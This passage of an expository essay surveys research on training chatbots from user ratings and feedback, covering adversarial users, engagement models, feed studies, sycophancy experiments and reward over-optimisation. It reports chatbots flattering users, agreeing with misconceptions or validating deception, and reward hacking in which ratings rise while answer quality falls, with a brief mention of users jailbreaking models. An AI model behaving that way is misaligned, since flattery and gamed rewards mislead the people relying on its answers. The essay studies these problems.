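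Comparing two answers to one prompt avoids much of this. Imagine that a user's reaction is the sum of a part due to the answer, $a$, a part due to the topic, $t$, and a part due to mood, $m$. When the same user compares two answers, topic and mood cancel:

$$(a_1 + t + m) - (a_2 + t + m) = a_1 - a_2$$

The cancellation isn't perfect, because mood can affect the comparison itself. For instance, a user may prefer the shorter answer when in a hurry and the longer one when at leisure. Comparisons don't remove selection either, because people can ignore the request to choose. But everyone who does choose has judged both answers, whereas separate thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may come from people who judged only one.

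Accuracy fell by only about 3% when Han and colleagues split up annotators' comparisons, but their dataset was too clean to show how much attribution matters. A label of 1 meant that an annotator had preferred the answer to another reply in the same conversation, so about half the answers on any topic carried a 1. A reward model therefore couldn't gain accuracy by learning that people like farewells and dislike refused refunds, as it can with real thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The annotators were also choosing between two final replies, so their choice was unlikely to reflect their opinion of an earlier one.

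The experiment also removed selection bias, because the answer kept from each pair was chosen at random. With thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users choose which answers to rate.

### Users who want the chatbot to fail

Some people talk to a chatbot to make it misbehave, and they may reward it when it does. Xu and colleagues called a BlenderBot conversation adversarial if a safety filter had flagged more than 5% of its messages. About 60,000 of the 227,000 conversations met this definition.

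Adversarial users' ratings were less reliable but still had some value. Crowdworkers approved of 81% of the messages these users had liked, compared with 92% in ordinary conversations. Part of this gap arose because the chatbot wrote worse messages in adversarial conversations, where crowdworkers approved of 77% of its unrated messages, compared with 85% in ordinary ones. Adversarial users also gave a thumbs-up less often, which limits their influence. Xu and colleagues conclude that much of these users' feedback may be genuine even when their messages are hostile.

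To reduce the remaining noise, the team trained a model on part of the ratings, used it to predict the rest, and dropped users whose ratings differed from the predictions too often. This can catch pranksters, but it can also remove sincere people with unusual tastes. The filtering raised the reward model's accuracy from 80.7% to 82.0%. A reward model trained on crowdworkers' labels reached 88.8% with about a quarter as many labels, though the comparison favours the crowdworkers somewhat because the test used only messages on which three annotators agreed. Adding the filtered user ratings to the crowdworkers' labels raised accuracy slightly, to 89.2%.

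How the team used the ratings also mattered. Training a smaller version of the chatbot directly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings didn't improve it significantly. The results improved when the team first trained a reward model on these ratings and used its predictions to label the chatbot's other messages, probably because this extends sparse ratings to more examples and smooths out some errors. The final chatbot, BlenderBot 3x, learned from a reward model that combined users' ratings, crowdworkers' labels and safety data. Evaluators rated 94.4% of its replies good, up from 85.3% for BlenderBot 3, but this result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from users' ratings.

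### Reading the user's next message

Users rarely click ratings, so a developer can instead use what people type next. Pang, Roller and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, tried this with 3.1 million BlenderBot messages and the users' replies. They trained classifiers to predict whether a message would get a reply, a long reply, or a reply with a positive or joyful tone. For each message it sent, the chatbot then wrote 20 candidates and chose the one the classifier scored highest.

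Crowdworkers compared the new version's messages with those from the unmodified chatbot. In the table, the lead is the percentage of comparisons that the new version won minus the percentage it lost. A language model judged the other three properties, and its judgements matched the researchers' more than 90% of the time.

| Signal used to select messages | Lead | Controversial | Unfriendly | Off topic |
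|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unmodified chatbot) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% | 11.5% |
| User replies at all | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% | 16.0% |
| Reply of at least 20 words | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% | 15.0% |
| Positive reply of at least 5 words | +6.5 | 9.5% | 6.0% | 11.0% |
| Joyful reply of at least 5 words | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% | 12.0% |

Selecting messages that were likely to get any reply made the chatbot more controversial, less friendly and more likely to stray from the topic, and people didn't like it more. Pang and colleagues suspect that some messages provoked users into replying once more. Selecting for most of the signals also raised the share of messages that asked for information, from 32.5% to as much as 60%, presumably because asking a question is an easy way to get a reply.

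Long replies were a better guide than replies of any length, and their 12-point lead was statistically significant. But the chatbot still became less friendly, perhaps because angry users can also write at length. Joyful replies gave a significant lead and halved the share of controversial messages. They look like the best of the four signals for a sociable chatbot, though Pang and colleagues note that avoiding controversy could also keep people from discussing serious matters such as injustice.

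### Complaints in the user's own words

Users' typed replies can also show what was wrong with an answer, which a thumbs-down can't. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, looked for praise and four kinds of complaint in two public collections of conversations, LMSYS and WildChat. Users complained by rephrasing the request, saying the answer was wrong, saying how to correct it, or asking for missing detail. In the 109 conversations they labelled by hand, nearly every user message from the fifth turn on contained feedback, and praise was rare. Users who are satisfied with the first answer often have no reason to write a fifth message, so the finding doesn't mean that nearly all answers are bad.

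Praise was a poor guide to what a chatbot should do. In both collections, the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than requests drawn at random. In LMSYS, many users who gave praise were jailbreaking the model (getting it to do things its developers had trained it to refuse) and praised it to encourage more.

Liu and colleagues then trained two small models towards answers that users had praised and away from those they had complained about. Mistral-7B, which started from low scores, improved. Vicuna-7B's score barely changed on MT-Bench, a test of short questions. On WildBench, which uses longer and harder requests, its score fell from 26.0 to 21.3 after training on LMSYS and to 24.3 after training on WildChat. Some of the noise came from the method. A language model had sorted the users' messages into praise, complaint or neither, and it matched the hand labels only 55%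 of the time. The researchers also assumed that feedback always concerned the latest answer, though they acknowledge that users sometimes mean an earlier one.

In another experiment, a stronger model used each user's complaint to rewrite the criticised answer, and the small models trained on the rewrites. Vicuna then scored between 6.7 and 6.9 on MT-Bench, compared with 6.2 to 6.4 when it trained on the stronger model's fresh answers to random requests. On WildBench, training on the rewrites led to a lower score than training on the fresh answers, about 24 compared with 29.

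Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that such tests undervalue complaints because the automatic judges miss the improvement. They planted errors in good answers, for example by removing the condition from a database command so that it would delete every account instead of only the inactive ones. They asked two models to revise the answers with and without feedback. The larger model fixed 96% of the answers when given a full explanation of the error and 86% without feedback, while the smaller one fixed 78% and 43%. In a smaller trial, telling the models only that something was wrong, which is about as much as a thumbs-down conveys, added 3 percentage points for the larger model and 10 for the smaller.

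The researchers next had an even stronger model judge the cases in which the larger model had fixed the error only with the help of feedback. The judge preferred the corrected answer in just 55% of them. The figure for real conversations was 34%, but it is less reliable because human checkers often disagreed with the automatic test of whether a complaint had been resolved. The finding gives some reason to discount the weak WildBench results. However, every planted complaint was true and concerned the answer in question, and the models revised single answers without further training. That part of the study did not involve selection or attribution, the two main difficulties with real ratings.

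Even a justified complaint may apply only to the person who made it. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a language model to classify real complaints by whether each should change the answer for everyone who asks the same question. The model classified only 48% as applying to everyone, and a human reviewer agreed with 86% of a sample of its classifications. One user asked for a pasta recipe and then said that it should be vegan. That complaint is useful for the user's next recipe, but a reward model that applied it to everyone would give lower scores to good recipes for people who aren't vegan.

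## Do people want what they rate highly?

Even if a user means the rating and the log attaches it to the right answer, the rating could differ from the user's considered judgement after checking the answer. People often choose things in the moment that they would rather not have chosen. Kleinberg and colleagues modelled this mathematically and compared platforms to a host refilling a bowl of crisps.

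### A user with two selves

In the model, a user looks at items such as posts or videos one after another. If an item appeals to the user's impulsive self, the user goes on to the next one without considering whether to stop. If not, the user's reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self gets value from the items until it has had enough. It also decides whether to open the app, knowing how the impulsive self will behave.

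The model uses four quantities:

- $\bar v$ is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it is still interested.
- $W$ is the value of whatever else the user could do in the time one item takes.
- $q$ is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- $p$ is the probability that an item appeals to the impulsive self. Kleinberg and colleagues call this moreishness.

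The expected net value of a session, $\mathbb{E}[S]$, and its expected length in items, $\mathbb{E}[T]$, are then:

$$\mathbb{E}[S] = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

The first term in each formula covers the part of the session the user wants, which lasts $1/(1-q)$ items on average. The second covers the items the user looks at after having had enough. These make the session longer but reduce its value, because each one subtracts $W$ and adds nothing. If the net value would be negative, the user stays away and both quantities are zero.

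Suppose $W$ is 1, $\bar v$ is 2 and $q$ is 0.8. The user wants five items and gains 1 from each. The table shows what happens as the platform makes its content more moreish and changes nothing else.

| Moreishness ($p$) | Items viewed | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

A platform that observes only session length would choose a moreishness of about 0.83, at which the user views ten items and gains nothing. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the user gains something at the starting values and only moreishness can vary, the level that maximises engagement leaves the user with a net value of exactly zero. Engagement rises with moreishness up to that level, but just above it the user quits altogether.

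The platform could instead leave moreishness at 0 and find content that holds the reflective self's interest for longer, raising $q$ to 0.9. The user would again view ten items, but with a net value of 10. The two changes would look equally good in an A/B test that measured session length.

The main formal result concerns a platform that can choose from a range of content. If the most engaging content is not the best for users, it must be more moreish than the best content, or hold the reflective self's interest for longer while giving less value per item, or both. The second can happen without any impulsiveness, for instance when someone sits through a series of instructional videos although one short video would have been enough. A chatbot that spread the rules on train refunds over five messages would have the same effect.

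Engagement can also be a good guide. Suppose moreishness never exceeds $\alpha$, and the value per item always lies within $\beta$ of some typical value $v_0$. By maximising engagement, the platform then costs the user at most

$$2\beta\,\mathbb{E}[T^*] + \frac{\alpha(v_0+\beta)}{1-\alpha}$$

where $T^*$ is the length of a session with the content that is best for the user. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 0.05, $v_0$ is 2 and the best session has five items, the loss is at most 0.61, out of a net value of about 5. Whether a given chatbot meets these conditions is an empirical question.

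The model of Kleinberg and colleagues is about engagement, so applying it to ratings requires deciding whether a rating reflects the user's impulsive self or reflective self. They treat a satisfaction survey as a noisy measure of the reflective self's value, and suggest that platforms compare survey answers with session length. Pressing "interesting" takes more thought than scrolling on but less than answering a survey, since users decide very quickly and generally before they have checked anything.

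### What people say about their feeds

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compares what people engage with on Twitter and what they say they want. In 2023 Twitter's ranking algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replies, retweets and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. That February, the researchers recruited 806 users and collected, for each one, the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants read the two sets in a random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

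Twitter users rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher overall than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations (a standard deviation is a measure of how widely the ratings vary). But they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological feed's political tweets. The algorithm's political tweets also expressed far more anger (0.75 standard deviations more) and left readers angrier. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than without it, even though users valued its tweets hardly any more overall and its political tweets less.

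These differences in ratings are small, and the participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. The result is also stronger evidence against using engagement to judge what people want than against using ratings, because the participants' answers were themselves quick ratings. It suggests that asking people gives a developer information that observing their behaviour doesn't.

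Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on those answers. From the roughly 20 tweets each participant had rated, they kept the ten that the participant most wanted to see. This feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the algorithm's. However, almost all the drop in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets by the other political side and attacks on the participant's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the algorithm's feed.

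The participants presumably gave these ratings sincerely, and many might stand by them on reflection. Milli and colleagues suggest that a preference for one's own political side may be partly deliberate. The small pool of tweets may also have exaggerated the effect. The algorithm had picked about half of them, and there may have been few civil tweets from the other side to choose from. Still, a chatbot that learned from "interesting" labels could come to agree with its users' politics even if every user rated thoughtfully.

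Asking people what they want also achieves little if the platform does not act on the answer. *Does This Button Work?* (Ricks and McCrosky, 2022), a study for Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, tested YouTube's feedback buttons in a randomised experiment, using data from 22,722 volunteers. It counted how often YouTube recommended videos similar to one that a user had already rejected.

| Control | Unwanted recommendations prevented |
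|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| Not interested | 11% |

Of YouTube's controls, "Not interested" is the most like a "not relevant" label, and it prevented the fewest unwanted recommendations. YouTube may have given these clicks little weight compared with what people watched, and Mozilla urged it to give them more. The click is also ambiguous. One user's history included a video about a grandmother who ate raw cookie dough. The user removed it, but YouTube kept recommending videos about other people's medical disasters, which Mozilla counted as unwanted. Another user might have rejected the same video because they were tired of that one story, and still been happy to watch the others.

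In Mozilla's survey, people said the controls made no difference to their recommendations. People who believe this have little reason to press a feedback button, or to press it with care. Mozilla was campaigning for better controls, so some caution is warranted, and figures from 2022 can't show how well the buttons work today.

### Corrections and flattery

People scrolling through a feed usually want to pass the time, but people often ask a chatbot a question because they want the right answer, which may be that they are mistaken. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, studied whether people's ratings favour replies that agree with the user.

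The researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers from a public set of annotators' comparisons and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. They then estimated how each feature affected the annotators' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest influences, although no single feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen. Annotators evidently like both truth and agreement, which becomes a problem when a truthful answer contradicts the user's beliefs.

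Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. They prepared three replies to each prompt: a bare correction, a correction that explained why the user was wrong, and a reply that agreed with the user. To make the third reply persuasive, they generated 4,096 versions and kept the one that a reward model scored highest.

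A different reward model, which Anthropic had used to train its chatbot Claude 2, scored the agreeing reply higher than the bare correction 95% of the time. Length and detail probably explain much of this result, since the bare corrections gave no reasons. When the correction came with an explanation, it usually scored higher than the agreeing reply. But on the misconceptions that Claude 2 rated most likely to be true, the agreeing reply still scored higher 45% of the time.

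The researchers also asked five crowdworkers to choose between two replies to each prompt, one that corrected the user's misconception with an explanation and one that agreed with it. The crowdworkers usually chose the correction, but did so less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They had no internet access. They were also not the people who held the mistaken belief, which Sharma and colleagues expected to make them more reliable. A user who already believes the claim might therefore be less reliable, though a user with something at stake might check it.

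A crowdworker who chose the false reply may have found it convincing. In that case the rating differs from the person's considered judgement because they lacked a fact, and learning it would change the rating. The person may instead have known that the reply was flattery and liked it anyway, and the experiment can't separate the two cases.

A reward model that sometimes favours agreement doesn't necessarily make a chatbot more sycophantic. When Sharma and colleagues used the Claude 2 reward model to pick the best of up to 32 replies, the chosen replies became less likely to repeat a user's mistake or to change a factual answer to suit the user. During reinforcement learning, however, Claude 2 became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to slant its feedback towards their opinions. Some sycophancy was already present when that stage began, so earlier training must have contributed.

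Papadatos and Freedman's result in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024) conflicts more directly with the idea that reward models favour flattery. They asked chatbots for feedback on poems, sometimes adding that the user really liked or really disliked the poem. GPT-4 then judged whether the feedback was more positive than it had been without the user's opinion. The chatbot Starling-LM gave more positive feedback on 70% of poems when told the user liked them and on 7% when told the user disliked them. The two figures would be similar for a chatbot that ignored the user's opinion.

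Starling's reinforcement learning seems to have caused little of this sycophancy. OpenChat-3.5, the model Starling's developers started from, was only marginally less sycophantic. OpenChat's feedback became less sycophantic when Papadatos and Freedman used Starling's reward model to choose among several of its replies, but more sycophantic when they used a different reward model, UltraRM.

Starling's reward model learned only from preferences generated by a language model, while UltraRM learned partly from people's. This difference fits the idea that human raters are the source of the bias towards agreement. But UltraRM is also nearly twice as large, and Papadatos and Freedman suggest that Starling's reward model may have been too small to learn the pattern. The difference in data is also a less convincing explanation because the language model that generated Starling's preferences was prone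 to sycophancy. Two reward models are too few to establish why they differ, but they do show that a reward model trained on preferences does not necessarily reward flattery.

### Advice that people like

A fact could correct a user's misconception, but someone who asks a chatbot whether they were right to walk out on a friend may never get such a correction. Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied this kind of advice in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026). According to the summary in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026), chatbots agreed with users far more than people did, even when the users described deceiving or manipulating someone. This validation made users less willing to repair their relationships, yet they rated the flattering advice higher.

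The study measured what people were willing to do, which isn't always what they go on to do. It is still stronger evidence against ratings than the misconception experiment, because the users were judging advice meant for them. It also raises a problem for the idea of considered judgement, since users may never find out that advice was bad. A user learns that the chatbot was wrong when a railway rejects a refund claim, but may go on thinking that the advice was good when a friendship fades because nobody apologised.

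Some users do notice flattery. Noshin and colleagues analysed 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum on ChatGPT, from the second half of 2025, a few months after OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update. Users recognised sycophancy by noticing stock phrases of praise, asking other chatbots the same question, or rewording a question and seeing the answer change. One user, who was relying on ChatGPT for a startup, deliberately proposed weak business ideas and found that it approved of them.

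Users also described ways of getting franker answers. Some told the chatbot to challenge their reasoning, or worded their questions to hide the answer they hoped for. Others skipped the compliments or switched to another product.

Noticing the flattery changed some people's opinion of earlier conversations. ChatGPT's praise had convinced one user that a project would succeed. When the user realised that the praise meant little, they lost all motivation and gave up the project. An earlier thumbs-up from this user would have been sincere, but they would later have wanted to take it back.

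Others knew that the chatbot was being agreeable and valued it for that. They included people who were isolated or dealing with trauma, and some said that validation had helped them recognise abuse or get through a crisis. One person who claimed to work in mental health defended the chatbot's affirming style as a form of healing. Their approval may well be their considered judgement, although people can be wrong about what helps them.

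Noshin and colleagues estimate that about 10% of the discussions expressed positive emotion towards sycophancy or related behaviour, and about 9% expressed negative sentiment. These estimates are rough because they come from matching words against lists. People who never noticed that a chatbot was flattering them are also unlikely to have posted about it. The study is therefore better evidence that both reactions exist than of how common each is.

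### The case for trusting ratings

A serious argument for taking users' ratings at face value is that users know what they were trying to do. Someone who complains to a chatbot about a bad day at work may want sympathy rather than a plan, and an outsider who marks down a sympathetic reply for lacking practical steps has then misunderstood the request. Han and colleagues favour user feedback for much the same reason.

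The usual alternatives have biases too. The company that writes the guidelines for annotators has commercial and legal interests that its users don't share. A mistake in those guidelines affects every rating the annotators give, whereas a careless click affects only one. Developers who try to infer users' considered judgement may also guess that users would, on reflection, want what the developers approve of. Developers with little interest in horoscopes or celebrity gossip, for example, can easily persuade themselves that nobody really wants them.

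On this view, overriding ratings is paternalistic because it treats adults as unable to judge their own interests and puts a company in charge of them. Kleinberg and colleagues' model is open to this objection because it assumes that a person's actual preferences are those of the reflective self. Suppose someone plans to spend the evening reading about pensions and instead swaps jokes with a chatbot for an hour. In the model, the jokes are a failure of self-control. But the person may decide the next morning that the jokes were a better use of the evening than the reading would have been.

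The objection is strongest when a developer wants to replace users' aims with better ones, and much weaker when the developer corrects a mistake about how to achieve an aim the user already has. For example, a user who asks whether a ticket is refundable wants to know the truth, so a developer who marks down a false answer serves the user's aim, even if the user gave that answer a thumbs-up.

A developer who trains a model on raw ratings is also deciding whose wishes count and which ones. This method gives first reactions priority over second thoughts, and it gives people who rate often more influence than people who rarely do.

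Some users tell a chatbot directly how they want it to treat them, for example by asking it to point out faulty reasoning. About 8% of the discussions that Noshin and colleagues analysed concerned custom instructions or prompts for reducing sycophancy. Following such an instruction respects the person's wishes, even if the same person gives a flattering answer a thumbs-up the next day. Most users never write one, so developers still have to decide how far to trust ordinary ratings.

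### Entertainment, facts and advice

The paternalism objection largely succeeds for entertainment. People looking for entertainment mostly want enjoyment, and they are the best judges of what they enjoy. If a user presses "interesting" on one story and not on another, a developer has little reason to second-guess the choice.

Ratings are less informative about how much entertainment people want. In the two-selves example with a moreishness of 0.8, the user views nine items, the last four after the reflective self has had enough. The user might press "interesting" on all nine and still regret the length of the session, which ratings of single items don't record. Ratings can therefore help a developer choose between two jokes, but the total number of hearts is a poor measure of how much the product benefits its users.

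People who ask factual questions usually want a true answer, but they often can't tell whether they got one. Their ratings can still show whether the answer was clear and addressed the question. Ratings can also be good evidence of accuracy when users test the answer, as a programmer does by running the code. In Sharma and colleagues' experiment, crowdworkers chose the correct reply most reliably when the misconception was easy to see through. When users don't test answers, then, their ratings may be least reliable on the questions where they most need help. A developer who prefers true answers to popular ones is hardly being paternalistic if the user wants a true answer.

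Personal advice is the hardest case. Suppose a user has quarrelled with her sister and asks whether to skip the sister's wedding. One reply says that skipping it would be completely understandable. Another sympathises, then asks how her absence might look to her sister in ten years. The user may rate the first reply higher, and she may be right to, because she knows the family history and the chatbot doesn't. If her sister has mistreated her for years, staying away may be best, and a chatbot trained always to urge reconciliation would give her bad advice.

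But the user rates the reply while she is still angry, and the chatbot has only her side of the story. Asking her again a year later would give her time to reconsider, though she still couldn't know how the other choice would have turned out. The decision also affects her sister, who can't rate the reply. Respect for the user's autonomy is a good reason to let her decide whether to go to the wedding, but a weaker reason to train a chatbot on her approval, because the chatbot will then give similar advice to other people about their own sisters.

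## How can training raise the rating while the answers get worse?

Users' ratings of a chatbot's answers may closely match their considered judgement at first, then stop matching it once a developer trains the chatbot on those ratings. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target.

### Quality and charm

Suppose an answer has two features, quality $q$ and charm $s$. Quality is what the user would value after checking the answer. Charm covers warmth, confidence, compliments and the like. An answer has limited room for both, so $q^2 + s^2$ can be at most 1. Users respond to both features, and charm counts double in their ratings:

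$$r = q + 2s$$

The chatbot starts with plain answers of middling quality, with $q = 0.5$ and $s = 0$.

Among ordinary answers, this rating can be a good guide to quality. If charm and quality are independent, and the variance of charm is a quarter that of quality, the correlation between rating and quality is 0.89. Differences in rating then come mostly from differences in quality, but only because ordinary answers are about equally charming. The developer can't tell from the correlation how much charm affects the rating.

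Training moves the answers in the direction in which the rating rises fastest. A unit of charm adds twice as much as a unit of quality, so the answers gain two units of charm for each unit of quality. After $t$ units of progress, they have $q = 0.5 + t$ and $s = 2t$. They reach the limit when

$$(0.5+t)^2 + (2t)^2 = 1, \qquad\text{or}\qquad 5t^2 + t - 0.75 = 0.$$

The positive solution is $t = 0.3$, which gives $q = 0.8$, $s = 0.6$ and a rating of 2.0. So far, training has improved both features.

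From here, the rating can rise only if the answers lose quality and gain charm. Training moves them along the limit until the rating stops rising, which happens when the ratio of quality to charm equals the ratio of their weights, 1 to 2. At that point $q = 1/\sqrt5$ and $s = 2/\sqrt5$.

| Stage of training | Quality | Charm | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Reaches the limit | 0.8 | 0.6 | 2.0 |
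| Partway along the limit | 0.6 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Highest rating | 0.447 | 0.894 | 2.24 |

Answers can end up worse than they were before training, even though the rating never fell. A chatbot that answers questions about train refunds might first learn to explain the rules clearly and kindly, then start leaving out awkward conditions to make room for reassurance.

The outcome is very different if charm has a weight of 0.2. The answers reach the limit at $q = 0.995$ and $s = 0.099$, and the rating peaks at $q = 0.981$ and $s = 0.196$. Quality still falls at the end, but by less than 0.02, and stays almost twice as high as at the start. An imperfect rating can therefore be fairly safe to maximise if it gives little weight to anything except quality.

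Training can also make a rare bad answer more frequent. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives the example of a model that produces two reasonable answers 49% of the time each and a poor one 2% of the time. The reward ranks the two reasonable answers correctly but is highest for the poor one. Testing the reward on typical output would probably miss this error, but strong optimisation would make the poor answer common.

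### Stopping early

When charm has double weight, a developer who stopped training at the limit would keep a quality of 0.8. That is the highest quality on that training path, though an answer with no charm could reach 1. It is hard to know when to stop, because the rating is still rising at that point. One solution is to have people carefully check a sample of answers as training proceeds.

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, offer another solution with much the same geometry. They treat the rating and the true goal as vectors and assume that the developer knows the largest possible angle $\theta$ between them. Their rule stops training once the rating gained per unit of distance falls below the length of the rating vector times $\sin\theta$. In the example, the weights $(1, 2)$ form an angle of 63° with pure quality, $(1, 0)$, so the threshold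 is 2.0. The rating rises by 2.24 per unit of distance before the limit and by only 1.0 just after it, so training stops at a quality of 0.8. However, a developer who knows the angle already knows roughly how much charm counts toward the rating.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small artificial environments, such as grids that a program has to cross. They generated pairs of true and proxy rewards at random and trained on the proxy. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of runs. Their rule prevented every such fall, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it stops training as soon as any true reward within the permitted angle could start to fall. The 19.3% figure depends on how the researchers generated the rewards, so it can't be applied to chatbots, but it does show that a fall is common and not inevitable.

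### Over-fitting and random noise

In over-optimisation, a model gets better at earning the reward, including on new prompts, but the reward no longer matches the goal. This is easy to confuse with over-fitting, in which a model learns peculiarities of its training examples and does worse on new examples of the same task. In *Lecture 9* of his RLHF course, Lambert calls over-optimisation a measurement problem rather than a generalization problem. The charm example involves no over-fitting, because the rating is exactly $q + 2s$ for every answer, and more ratings from the same users would only confirm that formula.

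The two problems can occur together, since a reward model can overfit the ratings it learned from. Lambert describes how Anthropic tested for overfitting. It split its comparisons into two halves, trained a reward model on each, trained a chatbot on the scores from one, and scored the chatbot's answers with both. If the two scores diverge, the chatbot is exploiting errors specific to one half of the data. But the test would miss a taste for charm that raters share, because it would appear in both halves and both reward models would overrate charming answers.

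Random noise has a different effect again. Suppose the rating $R$ is the sum of quality $Q$ and noise $Z$, which are independent and follow normal distributions. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the expected quality of an answer with rating $r$:

$$\mathbb{E}[Q \mid R=r] = \mathbb{E}[Q] + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(Q)}{\operatorname{Var}(Q)+\operatorname{Var}(Z)}\,\big(r-\mathbb{E}[Q]-\mathbb{E}[Z]\big)$$

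The fraction shrinks the rating towards the average. If quality and noise both have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, the fraction is one half, so an answer rated 2 has an expected quality of 1. On average, the top-rated of 10 answers has a rating of 2.18 and a quality of 1.09, and the top-rated of 100 has a rating of 3.55 and a quality of 1.77. Without noise, the top-rated of 100 would have an average quality of 2.51.

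The chosen answer is therefore worse than its rating suggests, and the gap grows with the number of candidates. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth. But quality still goes up as the developer considers more candidates, and Gao and colleagues point out that noise of this kind can't by itself make quality fall.

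This conclusion depends on extreme errors being very rare. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that huge ones are not rare enough, some policies can earn arbitrarily high rewards while being no better than the original model, even with the usual penalty for moving away from that model. If the errors are light-tailed, weakening the penalty lets the best policy reach arbitrarily high quality. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested appeared to have light-tailed errors.

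Accidental clicks in user ratings are therefore probably less dangerous than a shared preference for something other than quality. Such a preference doesn't cancel out, and the reward model learns it more precisely as the data grow.

### The "gold" reward model

Measuring over-optimisation directly is expensive because it requires new human ratings at every stage of training. In 2022 Gao and colleagues at OpenAI replaced the human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project, and treated its score, the "gold" reward, as the true rating. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels. Then they optimised answers for a smaller model's score and tracked how the gold reward changed.

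Gao and colleagues did this with reinforcement learning and with best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the reward model picks one of $n$ answers from an unchanged chatbot. In both cases, they used $d$, the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the original model, to measure how far the answers had moved. With best-of-$n$, the divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is about 5.9 for 1,000 answers and 10 for 60,000.

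The smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. These formulas fitted the gold score well:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\, d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d)$$

The original model scores 0. In each formula, $\alpha$ describes the initial benefit of optimisation and $\beta$ describes how strongly the harm builds up. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at a distance of $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and returns to 0 at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to 0 at about 2.7 times that distance.

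Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. This is good evidence that the formula does more than fit the data used to choose it. The reinforcement learning formula is known to be wrong at the start, where its slope is infinite.

Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so the gold score fell less under heavy optimisation. Training reward models on more comparisons also helped, though those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. The chatbot's size mattered less. The 6-billion-parameter version gained less from optimisation than the 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

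The standard safeguard in RLHF is to penalize divergence from the original model. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, this penalty made the gold score level off sooner but did not improve it at any given distance from the original model, so it worked much like stopping training early. They warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to answers unlike any the reward model had learned from. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, a reward model may learn to score them higher even at lengths where extra words no longer help. This is one way a reward model can give too much weight to charm. Raters can do the same, but the experiment leaves that out because it treats the gold model's scores as correct by definition. It therefore excludes answers that please people without serving them, including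 any that mislead raters. With real users, the gap between ratings and quality would add to the gap that Gao and colleagues measured.

### What later research has changed

Work from 2025 and 2026 supports the general pattern but suggests the fall is less certain. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that over-optimisation recurs across training methods and model sizes. Khalaf and colleagues prove that with best-of-$n$, as $n$ grows, true quality can only rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

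Whether the answers get worse as the rating rises depends on the kind of error in the reward. Overrating every answer by the same amount does no harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) uses this example to argue that the effect of errors depends on which behaviours they favour.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, fill a gap that Gao and colleagues had left, since the earlier team found no clean formula for the effect of more data. In their theory, the achievable gain in quality grows roughly as

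$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\, K\}}$$

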